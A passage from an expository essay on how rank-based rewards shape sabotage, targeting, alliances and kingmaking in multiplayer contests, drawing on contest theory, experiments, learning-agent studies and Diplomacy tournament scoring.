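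For a prize of 200, the predicted sabotage by each player falls by about 84%, from 49 units in a pair to 7.75 in a group of five. The amount each player receives falls by only about 37%, from 49 units to 31, because a player in the larger group has four attackers. Looking only at individual choices would therefore overstate how much the problem shrinks.

In Stäbler's experiment, participants competed for a prize of 18 euros in groups drawn at random each round from three or five potential contestants. In one part of the experiment, participants chose their effort and sabotage separately for each possible number of contestants, so Stäbler could compare the same person's choices across group sizes. The instructions called effort and sabotage "Option A" and "Option B". To make sabotage do real harm, Stäbler gave money to a charity according to the group's total performance, which sabotage reduced.

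Effort and sabotage fell as the number of contestants rose, as the model predicts. But participants chose more sabotage than predicted in groups of three, four and five. Stäbler suggests that people may enjoy winning more when they have more competitors to beat, or that some may be spiteful, and concludes that sabotage is not necessarily limited to contests with few contestants. The fall in sabotage supports Konrad, but the excess over the prediction suggests that adding contestants will reduce sabotage less than the theory implies.

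Stäbler knew of only one earlier experiment on a known number of competitors, by Harbring and Irlenbusch. Neither experiment let participants choose which rival to sabotage, so the central step in Konrad's argument still lacks a direct laboratory test. Carpenter and colleagues, who ran the envelope experiment, remarked that laboratory sabotage is almost always "diffuse and blunt".

### When only two players can win

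In the 1/(*N* − 1) rule, *N* is the number of equal players. Players who have fallen too far behind to win no longer reduce the gain from harming a rival who still can. Chowdhury and Gürtler consider a contestant who is sure that one opponent will beat all the others. The contestant then wins by finishing ahead of that opponent, and the formula for the chance of winning is the same as in a two-player contest.

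Suppose that two of ten players lead the other eight by more than one unit of output, and luck again lies between 0 and 1. None of the eight can finish first, so they gain nothing when one leader harms the other. A unit of harm therefore raises the attacker's chance of winning by 1, compared with 1/9 when all ten were level.

The change is gradual. If the eight trailing players are only half a unit behind, each still has some chance of winning, and the gain from harming the other leader is about 0.61. So a contest with many entrants can have nearly the same incentives as a two-player contest well before the trailing players lose all chance of winning.

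In a battle royale, the number of players falls as the game goes on. If ten equal players drop out one by one, then under uniform luck the gain from harming a given rival rises from 1/9 with ten players to 1/4 with five, 1/2 with three and 1 with two. If this is the only incentive, players should be least aggressive at the start and most aggressive at the end. A large starting field would therefore do little to discourage attacks in the final stage.

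### Prizes that grow with the number of players

So far the prize has stayed the same as players joined, but many ranking schemes work differently. One common scheme gives a player a fixed reward for each rival it beats. In the four-agent example, each rival beaten is worth one point, so the rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. A fifth player would raise the reward for first place to 4.

If each place is worth *d*, players are equal and luck is uniform, harming a target raises the attacker's chance of finishing ahead of it at a rate of 1 per unit of harm. The attacker therefore gains *d* per unit. This reward no longer shrinks as more players join, because moving ahead of the target is worth *d* even if another player finishes ahead of both. With ten players, each of the eight bystanders also gains *d*, and the target loses 9*d* because it becomes more likely to finish behind each of its nine rivals.

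Harming one rival is still worth only 1/(*N* − 1) as much as the same amount of effort, but the value of effort now rises with the number of rivals. Huang and colleagues show that, with three contestants, effort and sabotage have the same relationship for the chance of finishing last as for finishing first, so the relationship holds for any set of three prizes.

Since the gain from harming each rival stays constant and the number of rivals grows, total harm can grow quickly. If *d* is 0.1 in the earlier example with separate costs, each worker destroys 0.025 units of every rival's output, so one worker's total rises from 0.025 units in a pair to 0.225 in a group of ten. The whole group destroys 2.25 units, 45 times as much as the pair.

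An employer would find this scheme expensive, because the prizes add up to *d* for two players and 45*d* for ten. The designer of a training environment doesn't have this expense, because the reward is just a number. But if the designer rescales the rewards so that first place always gets 1 and last place 0, moving up one place is worth 1/(*N* − 1), and the gain from harming each rival again shrinks as more players join.

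A winner-take-all prize can also grow with the number of players. If each of *N* players pays the same entry fee and the winner receives all the fees, the gain from a unit of harm is *N*/(*N* − 1) fees. That is 2 fees with two players, 1.5 with three and about 1.1 with ten. The gain always stays above one fee, so adding players beyond the first few hardly reduces the incentive.

### Harm that costs nothing

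A shrinking reward discourages sabotage only if sabotage has a downside for the player who does it. If it has none, a player who wants to win has a reason to harm a rival even when this barely improves their chance of winning. In the envelope experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, each student had seven rivals, and under-reporting the rivals' work had no downside for the student and was widespread.

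*Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2019) studied much larger contests in which sabotage took almost no effort. Threadless, an online clothing company, held weekly T-shirt design competitions with an average of 407 entries. Members of the site, including the competing designers, could anonymously rate each design from 0 to 5 stars, and the company chose winners from the highest-rated designs. A designer could sabotage a specific rival by giving their entry 0 stars.

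Riedl and colleagues modelled a contest in which a designer's chance of winning is their share of all the rating points. In one example, ten strong designers and thirty weaker ones compete for $5,000, and a hundred other people vote without competing. If an act of sabotage costs a designer the equivalent of about 6 to 23 cents in effort or guilt, the strong designers all sabotage one another and the weaker ones sabotage nobody. So even with a large prize, the reward for one act is worth only cents, but giving a low rating may cost less than that.

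In the model, larger contests have more sabotage. If another strong designer joins, all the existing ones sabotage the newcomer, and the newcomer sabotages all of them. The number of acts therefore grows faster than the number of strong designers, as long as each act remains worthwhile. Each act also increases the attacker's share, which raises the gain from sabotaging the next rival, so a designer who finds it worth sabotaging one strong rival will sabotage them all.

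Riedl and colleagues looked for sabotage in 38 million ratings from 511 contests. They compared designers' ratings of entries they were competing against with their ratings in weeks when they weren't competing, adjusting for differences between raters and between designs. On average, they found no sabotage. Designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give an entry 0 stars when they were competing against it.

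Riedl and colleagues report that sabotage increased with contest size, contrary to Konrad's prediction. They estimate that designers gave rivals fewer zero-star ratings than they gave non-rivals, by 1.2 percentage points in the smallest contests and 0.4 in the largest. So the average designer became less lenient toward rivals as contests grew, but was still slightly lenient in the largest. They did find sabotage once they took ability into account. Competing made highly able designers up to 4.5% more likely to give one another zero stars, and designers at every level of ability sabotaged the very best.

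Far more designers inflated their own ratings than sabotaged rivals. About 75% rated their own entries, and 97% of those ratings were 5 stars. A higher rating for one's own design helps against every other entry, so this difference fits Konrad's comparison of effort and sabotage. Designers may also have felt less guilty about praising themselves than about marking down somebody else. Removing the potentially strategic ratings would have changed the winner in 12% of the contests, but this figure combines the effects of self-promotion and sabotage.

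The Threadless data are closer to Konrad's setting than the laboratory experiments are, because designers could choose which rivals to harm. But they cannot show how people respond to a shrinking reward when sabotage takes a lot of effort. Contests on the site also doubled in size between 2001 and 2005 and later grew further, so some of the difference in ratings between small and large contests may have come from changes in the community over time.

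## Which rivals does a rank reward make worth attacking?

Under winner-take-all, a player who can harm only one rival should usually target the strongest. Suppose three players compete for a prize of 1. Before luck, the leader's output is 0.2 above the runner-up's, which is 0.2 above the last player's. Luck again adds between 0 and 1 to each player's output, with every value equally likely. The leader then wins 61% of the time, the runner-up 28% and the last player 11%.

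If the runner-up does a small amount of harm to the leader, its chance of winning rises by 0.62 per unit of harm, compared with only 0.18 for the same harm to the last player. As in a contest between equals, harm helps only when the attacker and the target are nearly tied for first place. The runner-up is often nearly tied for first with the leader but rarely with the last player, because the leader usually finishes ahead of the runner-up, the last player, or both.

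Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, proves a general version of this. Suppose the attacker's expected output is *j* units below one rival's and *k* units below another's, where *j* is larger than *k* and either can be negative. As before, F(*x*) is the probability of luck below *x*, and f is its density. For an attacker with luck *x*, the gains are proportional to

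harming the stronger rival: f(*x* − *j*) × F(*x* − *k*)

harming the weaker rival: f(*x* − *k*) × F(*x* − *j*)

In each line, the first term measures the likelihood of a close finish with the target, and the second is the chance of beating the other rival. The second term is larger when the target is the stronger rival, because the weaker one is easier to beat. The first term could outweigh this if close finishes with the weaker rival were much more common. Münster rules that out by assuming F is log-concave, which means f(*x*)/F(*x*) falls as *x* rises. Most commonly used distributions satisfy this.

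*Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) also found that more able members of an organisation face more attacks. But in its model, sabotage does less damage to someone others are already sabotaging, so the player with the highest expected output does not always face the most sabotage.

Evidence from contests with many players mostly suggests that stronger rivals attract more sabotage, as the top designers did at Threadless. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention that male bowerbirds destroy each other's decorated nests and do more damage to those that researchers have decorated with an unusually large number of berries. In judo, lower-ranked fighters commit more of the fouls and higher-ranked fighters suffer more of them, but each fighter has only one opponent, so this is weak evidence about how people choose between targets.

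Some psychologists have found that victims of workplace bullying are more punctual and conscientious than their colleagues, and others that victims tend to be unassertive and bad at handling conflict. Münster suggests that competition could explain both findings, since a worker may be worth sabotaging either as a dangerous rival or as an easy victim. In a version of the model where some workers are easier to harm than others, the easy victims end up with the lowest chance of promotion. Psychologists often explain the bullying of high achievers instead by saying that high achievers break the norms of their group.

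### How sabotage evens out the chances of winning

If everyone concentrates on the strongest rival, that rival's advantage shrinks. Münster shows that the advantage can disappear when a unit of sabotage destroys the same amount of output whoever the target is, and the effort sabotage takes depends only on the total amount a worker does. A worker who is sabotaging two rivals with different chances of winning could then shift a little sabotage from the weaker one to the stronger one and win more often with no extra effort. If all the workers sabotage all their rivals, these shifts stop only when everyone has the same chance of winning.

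For example, two able workers and one less able worker compete for a prize of 0.3, with the same distribution of luck as before. For an able worker, effort *e* costs *e*²/2 and a total of *T* units of sabotage costs *T*²/2. Both costs are twice as high for the less able worker. Münster's conditions then give the following result.

| | Each able worker | Less able worker |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.300 | 0.150 |
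| Output lost to sabotage | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Output left, before luck | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected prize minus costs | 0.044 | 0.072 |

The able workers each produce twice as much as the less able worker, but they lose more than half of it to sabotage and win no more often. They are worse off than the less able worker because they spend more on effort and sabotage for the same chance of the prize. If another job offered each worker 0.06, either able worker would gain by leaving and the less able one would stay. Münster concludes that a tournament may attract only the least able candidates, so one of them is certain to get the promotion.

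Whether able workers are better off depends on how quickly the burden of effort rises. If it rises steeply enough, they do only slightly more work than others and bear less of a burden, so they are better off. An employer could also pay everyone a fixed sum for taking part, but would then pay the less able workers more than it needed to attract them.

The chances even out completely only if the workers are similar enough in ability. With two able workers and one less able one, Münster's limit is a cost ratio of 2.5, provided that luck matters enough. With ten workers, two of them able, the limit is about 1.6. Beyond the limit, nobody sabotages the weaker workers, and the able ones keep some of their advantage. In this model, sabotage by the other workers narrows the gap between two rivals but never reverses it.

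### The danger of leading early

In a contest with several rounds, doing well early makes a player a target later. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009) studies three players who compete over two rounds. In each round, a player can move forward one step for free and can push one rival back one step at a small cost. Whoever is furthest ahead at the end wins, and a random draw settles any tie. The table shows the chances of winning from several positions at the start of the second round, when players concentrate their attacks on those in front.

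| Position before the final round | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| All three level | 1/3 each |
| One player leads the other two by one step | Leader 0, others 1/2 each |
| Two players lead the third by one step | Leaders 1/4 each, third player 1/2 |
| One player leads the other two by two steps | Leader 1/2, others 1/4 each |
| One player leads by three steps or more | Leader 1 |

A lone leader who is one step ahead is certain to lose. All three players move forward, each rival pushes the leader back one step, and the leader finishes one step behind them. A lead of three steps is safe because two attacks can't remove it.

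If the players start level, they may therefore all stand still in the first round, even though moving forward is free. Anyone who moved forward alone would become the sole leader and lose. Moving forward together would keep the players level, but a player who stayed back while the others moved would be one step behind two leaders and win half the time. Gürtler and Münster show that everyone moving forward can still be an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if players expect second-round attacks to fall less heavily on whoever is ahead. They find this less plausible because the player in front is an obvious target.

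Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a later model by Gürtler and Münster in which players also suffer psychologically from being a target. Players in that model may help their rivals or even sabotage themselves in the early rounds. Ishida (2006), in *Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments*, finds that players in a two-player contest have a similar reason to hide their ability, because those who show high ability early risk becoming targets later.

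Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, tested this reasoning in three-person laboratory contests. Participants who were leading at the start of the final round were sabotaged more than the others, and expecting this made people work less in the early rounds. When the experimenters hid the intermediate standings, participants could not tell which rival was ahead and target them, and they worked harder early on.

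This is unusually direct evidence about whom people choose to sabotage, because each participant had two rivals and could see which was ahead. It supports the prediction that leaders attract sabotage and that people hold back to avoid it. The starkest version of the theory also predicts that people will stop working altogether, which participants did not do.

An organiser cannot always hide the standings. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that if an organiser runs the contest repeatedly and announces the winners, everyone will soon know who the strong contestants are. Bringing in newcomers of unknown ability may help. The organiser may also be tempted to reveal the standings. Gürtler and Harbring find that an organiser who cannot commit to a policy in advance reveals the standings when contestants are close together. Contestants could then infer from the organiser's silence that someone has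 a large lead.

Lazear suggested separating competing workers, for instance in different offices, to make sabotage harder. Münster adds that workers who rarely see each other are less likely to know who their strongest rival is, so separation should also help the best worker win.

### The three-way duel

In the contests above, an attack weakens a rival. When an attack eliminates a rival instead, the attacker also has to consider what the survivors will do next. Shubik studied this problem in 1954 using the truel, a duel among three people.

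Suppose three players, X, Y and Z, take turns shooting in that order until only one is left. X hits a target with probability 1/3, Y with probability 2/3, and Z always. Anyone hit is out. Each player can aim at either rival or miss on purpose, and cares only about being the last one left.

The solution starts from the end, when only two players are left. If X and Y remain and X shoots first, let *p* be X's chance of winning. X either hits at once, or both players miss and the situation repeats:

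*p* = 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) × *p*, so *p* = 3/7

If Y shoots first, X wins only if Y misses and X then wins from the position above. The chance is 1/3 × 3/7 = 1/7. Against Z, X wins with probability 1/3 when X shoots first and never wins when Z shoots first.

With all three still in, the choices are as follows.

- **Z's turn.** If Z removes Y, X gets one shot and Z survives with probability 2/3. If Z removes X, Y gets the shot and Z survives with probability only 1/3. Z therefore shoots Y.
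- **Y's turn.** Z will shoot Y next unless Y removes Z, so Y aims at Z.
- **X's turn.** If X misses on purpose, Y shoots at Z. With probability 2/3, Y hits, and X faces Y with the first shot. With probability 1/3, Y misses, Z shoots Y, and X gets one shot at Z.

By missing on purpose, X therefore wins with probability

(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 2/7 + 1/9 = 25/63

Aiming at someone is worse for X than missing on purpose. An accidental miss has the same result as a deliberate one, so the difference lies in what happens after a hit.

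| X's first move | X's chance after a hit | X's overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at Y | 0 | 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26% |
| Aim at Z | 1/7 | (1/3 × 1/7) + (2/3 × 25/63) = 59/189, or 31% |
| Miss on purpose | No hit | 25/63, or 40% |

When X misses on purpose, Y wins by hitting Z and then beating X, who shoots first in their duel. The probability of this is 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63, or 38%. Z wins if Y misses, Z hits Y, and X then misses Z, which has a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63, or 22%. X wins the remaining 25/63 of the time, or 40%, so the players' chances of winning are in reverse order of their accuracy.

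If X had to aim at someone, Z would still be the better target. But Y was about to shoot at Z, so hitting Z would leave X as Y's only target. This danger doesn't arise in a two-player duel, where removing the rival ends the contest, so missing on purpose is pointless there.

The ranking of the players' chances depends on the order in which they shoot. If Z went first, Z would remove Y immediately and win with probability 2/3, leaving X with a 1/3 chance and Y with none.

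### Reasons to attack a weaker rival

Players may want to eliminate a weak rival before the final round. In Gürtler and Münster's two-round model, a player who is one step behind two leaders when the second round starts has a 1/2 chance of winning, because the leaders attract all the sabotage. If that player is two steps behind, they have no chance of winning and each leader has a 1/2 chance. Two players who start the contest one step ahead therefore have a strong reason to push the third player further back in the first round.

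How often the players attack depends on the cost. If the prize is 100 and an attack costs 2, Gürtler and Münster's formulas imply that each leader attacks the third player in the first round with a probability of about 97%, while the third player attacks each leader with a probability of less than 4%. The leaders don't attack every time because one successful attack is enough, and each would rather let the other pay for it.

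A knockout contest can also make future opponents worth attacking. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models a contest with two semifinals and a final, in which players can sabotage someone they might meet later. The ablest player may help the weaker player in the other semifinal by sabotaging the stronger one, in order to face an easier opponent in the final. Pairing players off therefore doesn't fully protect strong players from rivals outside their own match.

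When the rivals are teams, the weakest member of the other team may be the best target. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Gürtler (2008) in which each member's effort has diminishing returns and members' contributions depend on one another. Harming the least productive member can then reduce the team's output the most.

### How the prizes change the target

The other exceptions come from how the prizes are spread over the places. For the first three-player example, in which the players are 0.2 apart, the table shows how much a unit of harm is worth to each attacker under winner-take-all, under graded places that pay 1, ½ and 0, and under a last-place penalty of 1.

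| Attack | Winner-take-all | Graded places | Last-place penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader attacks runner-up | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Leader attacks last player | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Runner-up attacks leader | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Runner-up attacks last player | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Last player attacks leader | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Last player attacks runner-up | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

In a three-player contest, each player gains most by attacking the stronger rival under winner-take-all and the weaker rival under a last-place penalty. With the penalty, an attack helps when the attacker and the target are nearly tied for last, because the attacker escapes the penalty by pushing the target below them.

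When each place carries a different reward, a player can gain by attacking any rival it is nearly tied with, wherever in the ranking the near-tie falls. Among three players, the leader and the last player both gain most by attacking the runner-up, who is closest to them. The runner-up gains equally from attacking either of them. Attacking the leader mainly raises the runner-up's chance of finishing first, while attacking the last player mainly lowers the runner-up's chance of finishing last.

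There is some indirect evidence that people sabotage rivals of similar strength. Del Corral and colleagues found that players in Spanish football were less likely to be sent off when the goal difference was larger. In British horse racing, Brown and Chowdhury (2014) found less dangerous riding and less bumping and blocking of other horses when the horses differed more in ability. Handicaps, which give better horses more weight to carry, increased these incidents. Chowdhury and Gürtler conclude that sabotage is more common between contestants of similar ability. These studies show that close contests have more sabotage, but not that a competitor with several rivals attacks the nearest one.

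Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Yumoto (2003) with predicting that contestants will sabotage the weakest player when last place earns less and all other places earn the same. Able players then have less reason to stay out of the contest. If the contest has several rounds, everyone also has a reason to work hard early, because falling behind attracts attacks. In Gürtler and Münster's model, by contrast, players have an incentive to hold back. Tenhou's scale for top mahjong players has some of the effects Yumoto predicts, because it heavily penalizes fourth place, which is last.

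Huang and colleagues examine the prize structures between these extremes in three-player contests. If the second and third prizes are equal, contestants do best to attack the stronger of their two rivals. Under a common assumption about the distribution of luck, they do best to attack the weaker one if the first and second prizes are equal. When all three prizes differ, the best target depends on the distribution of luck and on whether the larger prize gap is at the top or the bottom.

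Under suitable conditions on luck and costs, a large enough gap between the second and third prizes leads each contestant to attack only the weaker of the other two. The two ablest both attack the weakest, the weakest attacks the one in the middle, and nobody attacks the ablest. Sabotage no longer evens out the chances of winning, and the ablest contestant is the most likely to win. An employer who wants to promote the best worker might therefore do better to offer a valuable second prize than to give everything to the winner, though the workers would still sabotage one another.

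## When do players ally, hold back or decide who wins?

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who has already lost cannot affect anyone's reward, because the total is fixed and the loser's share can no longer change. There is also nobody to ally with. With three or more players, alliances become possible, and a player who can no longer win may still decide who does, acting as a kingmaker.

### The three gladiators

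Suppose three gladiators have strengths of 3, 4 and 5, and the last one alive wins. They take turns, and on each turn a gladiator must choose another to fight. The weaker fighter dies, and the stronger one loses strength equal to the victim's. The table shows what follows from each possible first fight.

| First fight | Survivor's remaining strength | Winner | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
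| 5 against 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 against 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 against 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The gladiator who stays out of the first fight always wins, because that fight leaves its survivor too weak. The gladiator who moves first has to fight, so it cannot win, but as kingmaker it chooses which of the others does. If the 5 moves first, it can attack the 4, so that the 3 wins, or attack the 3, so that the 4 wins.

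If the rules let gladiators refuse to fight, none would want to start a fight. Players may also hold back when attacking does not weaken them. Suppose any two of the three can join forces and eliminate the third without losing strength, and the stronger of the two then turns on the weaker. The weakest player should refuse to join either of the others, and the middle player should refuse to join the strongest, so no alliance forms. Economists have used this argument to explain why the members of a ruling junta may leave one another alone. The weakest player in the three-way duel missed on purpose for a similar reason.

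### What a beaten player learns

Under winner-take-all, a player who can no longer win gets nothing whatever it does. Many reinforcement-learning methods make an action more likely if the reward that follows is higher than the program expected, and less likely if it is lower. When every action leads to zero reward and the program expects zero, training neither encourages nor discourages harming a rival.

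The program still has to act. It normally uses the same network in every position, so it may keep attacking because attacks helped when it could still win. Its choices may also become more random. Many training methods add a small bonus for unpredictable choices to keep the program exploring, and this bonus has more influence when all actions earn the same reward.

Hughes and colleagues saw this happen in a three-player game in which players could throw away their chips or give them to a rival. Two players had an arrangement that left the third unable to win. The third had learned to throw its chips away, but once this no longer affected its reward, its choices began to fluctuate at random. Under the game's rules, one random gift from the third player could have turned a tie between the other two into a win for one.

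The main reward has no effect on what a beaten player does, so a very small secondary reward can determine it. A slight penalty for attacking would be enough to make the player stop, and a slight bonus for eliminations enough to make it keep attacking.

People in this position sometimes act on a grudge, and other players can exploit this. Siobhan Nolen, who helps organise tournaments of the board game Diplomacy, told the players' magazine Diplomacy World about winning a first tournament in 2017. In the last round, Nolen persuaded one player to betray an ally who had a reputation for reacting strongly. The betrayed player immediately started helping Nolen, who won the game.

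A kingmaker can also bargain if the game allows draws. It can offer the two remaining contenders a three-way draw and threaten that if either refuses, it will help the other win. The threat is believable because the kingmaker is no worse off for carrying it out.

### What graded places restore, and what they cost

Graded places can give a player who cannot win a stake in which rival it attacks. If second place is worth more than last, the 4 should attack the 3 when the 4 moves first, because it then finishes second, whereas attacking the 5 would put it last. But the 5 finishes second and the 3 finishes last whichever rival they attack, so both remain kingmakers with no stake in their choice.

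A drawback of graded places is that players have less reason to challenge the leader. The 4, for instance, now kills the weakest gladiator and lets the strongest win. More generally, suppose first place is worth 1, second ½ and last 0. A player who is safely second can attack the leader, finishing first if the attack succeeds and last if it fails. Under winner-take-all, the attack is worthwhile if it has any chance of success, but under graded places it has to succeed more than half the time.

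### Alliance dilemmas

Two players who could both gain by uniting against a third still have to trust each other. Hughes and colleagues call this problem an alliance dilemma. Their definition starts from a social dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if it meets three conditions:

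- R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
- R > S, so a cooperator wants the other player to cooperate too.
- T > R, P > S, or both. Hughes and colleagues call the first case greed, because a player gains by exploiting a cooperator, and the second fear, because a player who expects the other to defect does better by defecting as well.

An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that arises between two players in a larger zero-sum game once the other players' strategies are fixed. It is strict if 2R is also greater than T + S, so that the pair does better by cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

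Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games to find out how common these dilemmas are. Each player chose one of two actions, and the players divided a prize of 1. If all three chose the same action, they got a third each. Otherwise, the odd one out got a share that varied from game to game, and the other two split the rest equally. One player was stubborn, meaning it followed a fixed policy, and the researchers tried 11 such policies in each game.

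In 54% of the games, at least one of these policies put the other two players in an alliance dilemma. Of those dilemmas, 12% were strict. Alliance dilemmas were more common when the stubborn player was more predictable. The 54% applies only to this family of very simple games, so it is weak evidence of how often the problem comes up in actual contests.

### Why learners fail to ally

Hughes and colleagues studied learning programs in two of these games. In Matching, the odd one out gets nothing and the other two players get ½ each. In Odd One Out, the odd one out takes everything. The table shows the rewards of two learners when the third, stubborn player always chooses the same action. A learner cooperates in Matching by choosing the opposite action to the stubborn player's, and in Odd One Out by choosing the same action.

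| Learners' choices | Matching | Odd One Out |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | ½ each | ⅓ each |
| Only one cooperates | Cooperator 0, defector ½ | Cooperator 0, defector 1 |
| Neither cooperates | ⅓ each | 0 each |

In Matching, the learners can leave the stubborn player with nothing if they both cooperate. But suppose one learner's partner cooperates with probability *y*. The learner can then expect

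cooperating: *y*/2

defecting: *y*/2 + (1 − *y*)/3

Defecting is better unless the partner is certain to cooperate, so the learners gradually came to copy the stubborn player. They ended up with ⅓ each, although an alliance would have earned them ½ each.

The problem in Odd One Out is greed. A learner earns *y*/3 by cooperating and *y* by defecting, where *y* is the probability that its partner cooperates, so it does better by defecting whenever its partner might cooperate. If both learners cooperated three-quarters of the time, they would average ⅜ each. Instead, learning tended toward a point where neither ever cooperated, both got nothing, and the stubborn player won everything. The outcome was less predictable than in Matching, since small differences in starting point or learning speed could lead to very different learning paths.

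In both games, an alliance between the learners would have hurt the stubborn player, but they couldn't trust each other enough to form one. A rank reward can therefore give two players a reason to gang up on a third without training them to do it.

### Contracts between agents

Gifting, the game with the chips, has the same problem but takes more moves. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own color. On each turn, a player must give one of these chips to a rival or throw it away. After 15 turns, whoever has the most chips, counting all colors, wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it. If everyone throws everything away, all three tie and get ⅓ each. Two players who exchange chips can get ½ each, but each would do better by accepting a gift and giving nothing back.

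Hughes and colleagues trained three programs that learned independently. The programs soon stopped giving each other chips, and their games ended in three-way ties. The researchers then replaced one program with a bot that copied one of the remaining two. The copied program learned that its gifts would be returned, began giving chips to the bot, and tied with it for first. So a program could learn to reciprocate with a reliable partner, but the three programs did not learn to do so with each other.

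The researchers then let programs make contracts. On each turn, a program could propose a contract that named a partner and the action each would take. If two programs proposed the same contract, they had to carry it out. When two programs could make contracts and the third could not, the pair consistently shared first place and the third got nothing. When all three could make contracts, they competed for partners, and their rewards fluctuated during training. Across 50 games played after training, programs that signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips.

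In a later version, a program could break its contract, but it lost a point if it didn't do what it had promised within six steps. This version was harder to learn because programs acted at random early in training and often broke their contracts. The easiest way to avoid the penalty was never to sign. Hughes and colleagues therefore required any program that was free to sign a contract to offer a randomly chosen one at least half the time during training.

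The programs first signed contracts to throw chips away, but later did better by exchanging them. Eventually, two programs would share the prize and leave the third with nothing. When contracts were not binding, the programs gave fewer gifts, probably because a partner might break its promise. The researchers supplied the enforcement system in each version, so the experiments do not show that programs would develop one themselves.

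*Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), an overview of work at DeepMind, describes agents that learned to negotiate who would be on a team. They divided the gains roughly in line with power indices, which measure how much a coalition depends on each member. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists papers on formal contracts in social dilemmas and on gifts between learning agents. Such mechanisms make it easier for agents to trust each other, but in a zero-sum contest they also make it easier to gang up on another player.

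### Scoring a game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a game for seven players on a map of Europe with 34 supply centers. Each center lets its owner maintain one army or fleet, and a player who controls 18 centers wins outright. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Units can support another player's attack, and a player is unlikely to win without this kind of help, but no agreement between players is binding.

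Most games end in a draw, and the rulebooks have never made it clear what a draw is worth. Brandon Fogel, in Diplomacy World (2020), argues that this leaves the game incomplete, because players do not know what to aim for when they cannot win. Tournament organisers have therefore invented scoring systems. The main ones give 100 points for an outright win but divide the points for a draw differently:

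- **Draw-size scoring** gives every survivor an equal share.
- **Sum-of-squares scoring** gives each player a share in proportion to the square of their number of centers.
- **Rank scoring** depends mainly on place. C-Diplo, for instance, gives 38, 14 and 7 points to the top three players, along with one point for each center and one for taking part.
- **Tribute**, a system that Fogel helped design, gives one point for each center and divides 66 points equally among the survivors. Each of the others then pays the leader one point for every center the leader has above six.

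*Tournament Scoring* (2020), a series of blog posts, uses a game in which England finished with 12 centers, Russia with 9, Turkey with 8 and Italy with 5. The other three players had been eliminated.

| Player | Centers | Draw-size | Sum of squares | C-Diplo | Tribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 12 | 25 | 45.9 | 51 | 46.5 |
| Russia | 9 | 25 | 25.8 | 24 | 19.5 |
| Turkey | 8 | 25 | 20.4 | 16 | 18.5 |
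| Italy | 5 | 25 | 8.0 | 6 | 15.5 |
| Each eliminated player | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If Russia and Turkey eliminate Italy and divide its centers, they have 11 each and England still leads with 12. Under draw-size scoring, England gains 8.3 points because one fewer player survives. Under sum of squares, it loses 8.6 because its rivals have grown. Its score doesn't change under C-Diplo and falls by half a point under Tribute. England therefore has a reason to help the attack under draw-size scoring and to defend Italy under sum of squares.

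### What players and organisers report

Draw-size scoring makes survival worthwhile for a small power, but it also gives every other survivor a reason to eliminate that power, which players call draw-whittling. Luiz Neto, also writing in Diplomacy World (2020), notes the paradox that larger players hunt down the small ones the system was meant to reward for surviving. One organiser, Manus Hand, gives small survivors more points than large ones. Hand thinks they have played better because they survived when everyone else had a reason to eliminate them.

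*Tournament Scoring* also says that draw-size scoring produces dull games, because players rarely break an alliance to try for an outright win. Fogel agrees that draw-size scoring encourages players to find a good ally early and stay with them. Sum-of-squares scoring instead encourages them to betray that ally mid-game and try to capture many centers. It has replaced draw-size scoring as the most popular system in North America, partly because many players find the games more exciting.

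The drawback of sum-of-squares scoring is that a small power has very little to lose. In a draw with centers divided 17, 16 and 1, the smallest player gets 1/546 of the points, even if it prevented an outright win. In *Why Players Prefer Draw-Size Scoring* (2019), an online discussion, one player complained that the system encourages small powers to give up, which can ruin the game for everyone. Fogel reports that players with three centers or fewer often turn to "janissarying", or serving another player's interests. These players have almost as little to lose as the beaten program under winner-take-all.

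But leaders may want small powers to survive. If a center passes from Russia to Italy in the example, England's score rises from 45.9 to 46.8, although England has gained nothing on the board. A player quoted in the same issue as Fogel's article objected that it made no sense to keep "hangers on" in the game.

Rank scoring gives players a strong reason to take the lead. Fogel calculates that taking the lead is worth about 20 points on average under C-Diplo, but once a player is ahead, each extra center adds only one point. Players below the leader usually have little reason to cooperate against it. Fogel finds that small powers almost always do better to take a center from each other than from the leader under C-Diplo, draw-size scoring and a rank system called Carnage. These calculations leave out longer plans because they consider only the next center to change hands. They also treat every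 possible position as equally likely.

Carnage also gives points to eliminated players. One participant in the online discussion pointed out that a player is therefore better off losing and letting the others draw than handing somebody an outright win. The participant thought the two results should count the same, but graded places here give a beaten player a reason not to become a kingmaker.

A good reward for second place can give a player a reason to let someone else win. *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems* (Birsan, 2003) describes two tournaments at which a strong player in second place could score more by doing so. At DixieCon, second place in a game with a winner earned 70 points, a share in a five-way draw earned 88.8, and each center added 4. A player who had to give up five centers to force the draw would therefore lose 20 points for the centers and gain 18.8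 from the draw.

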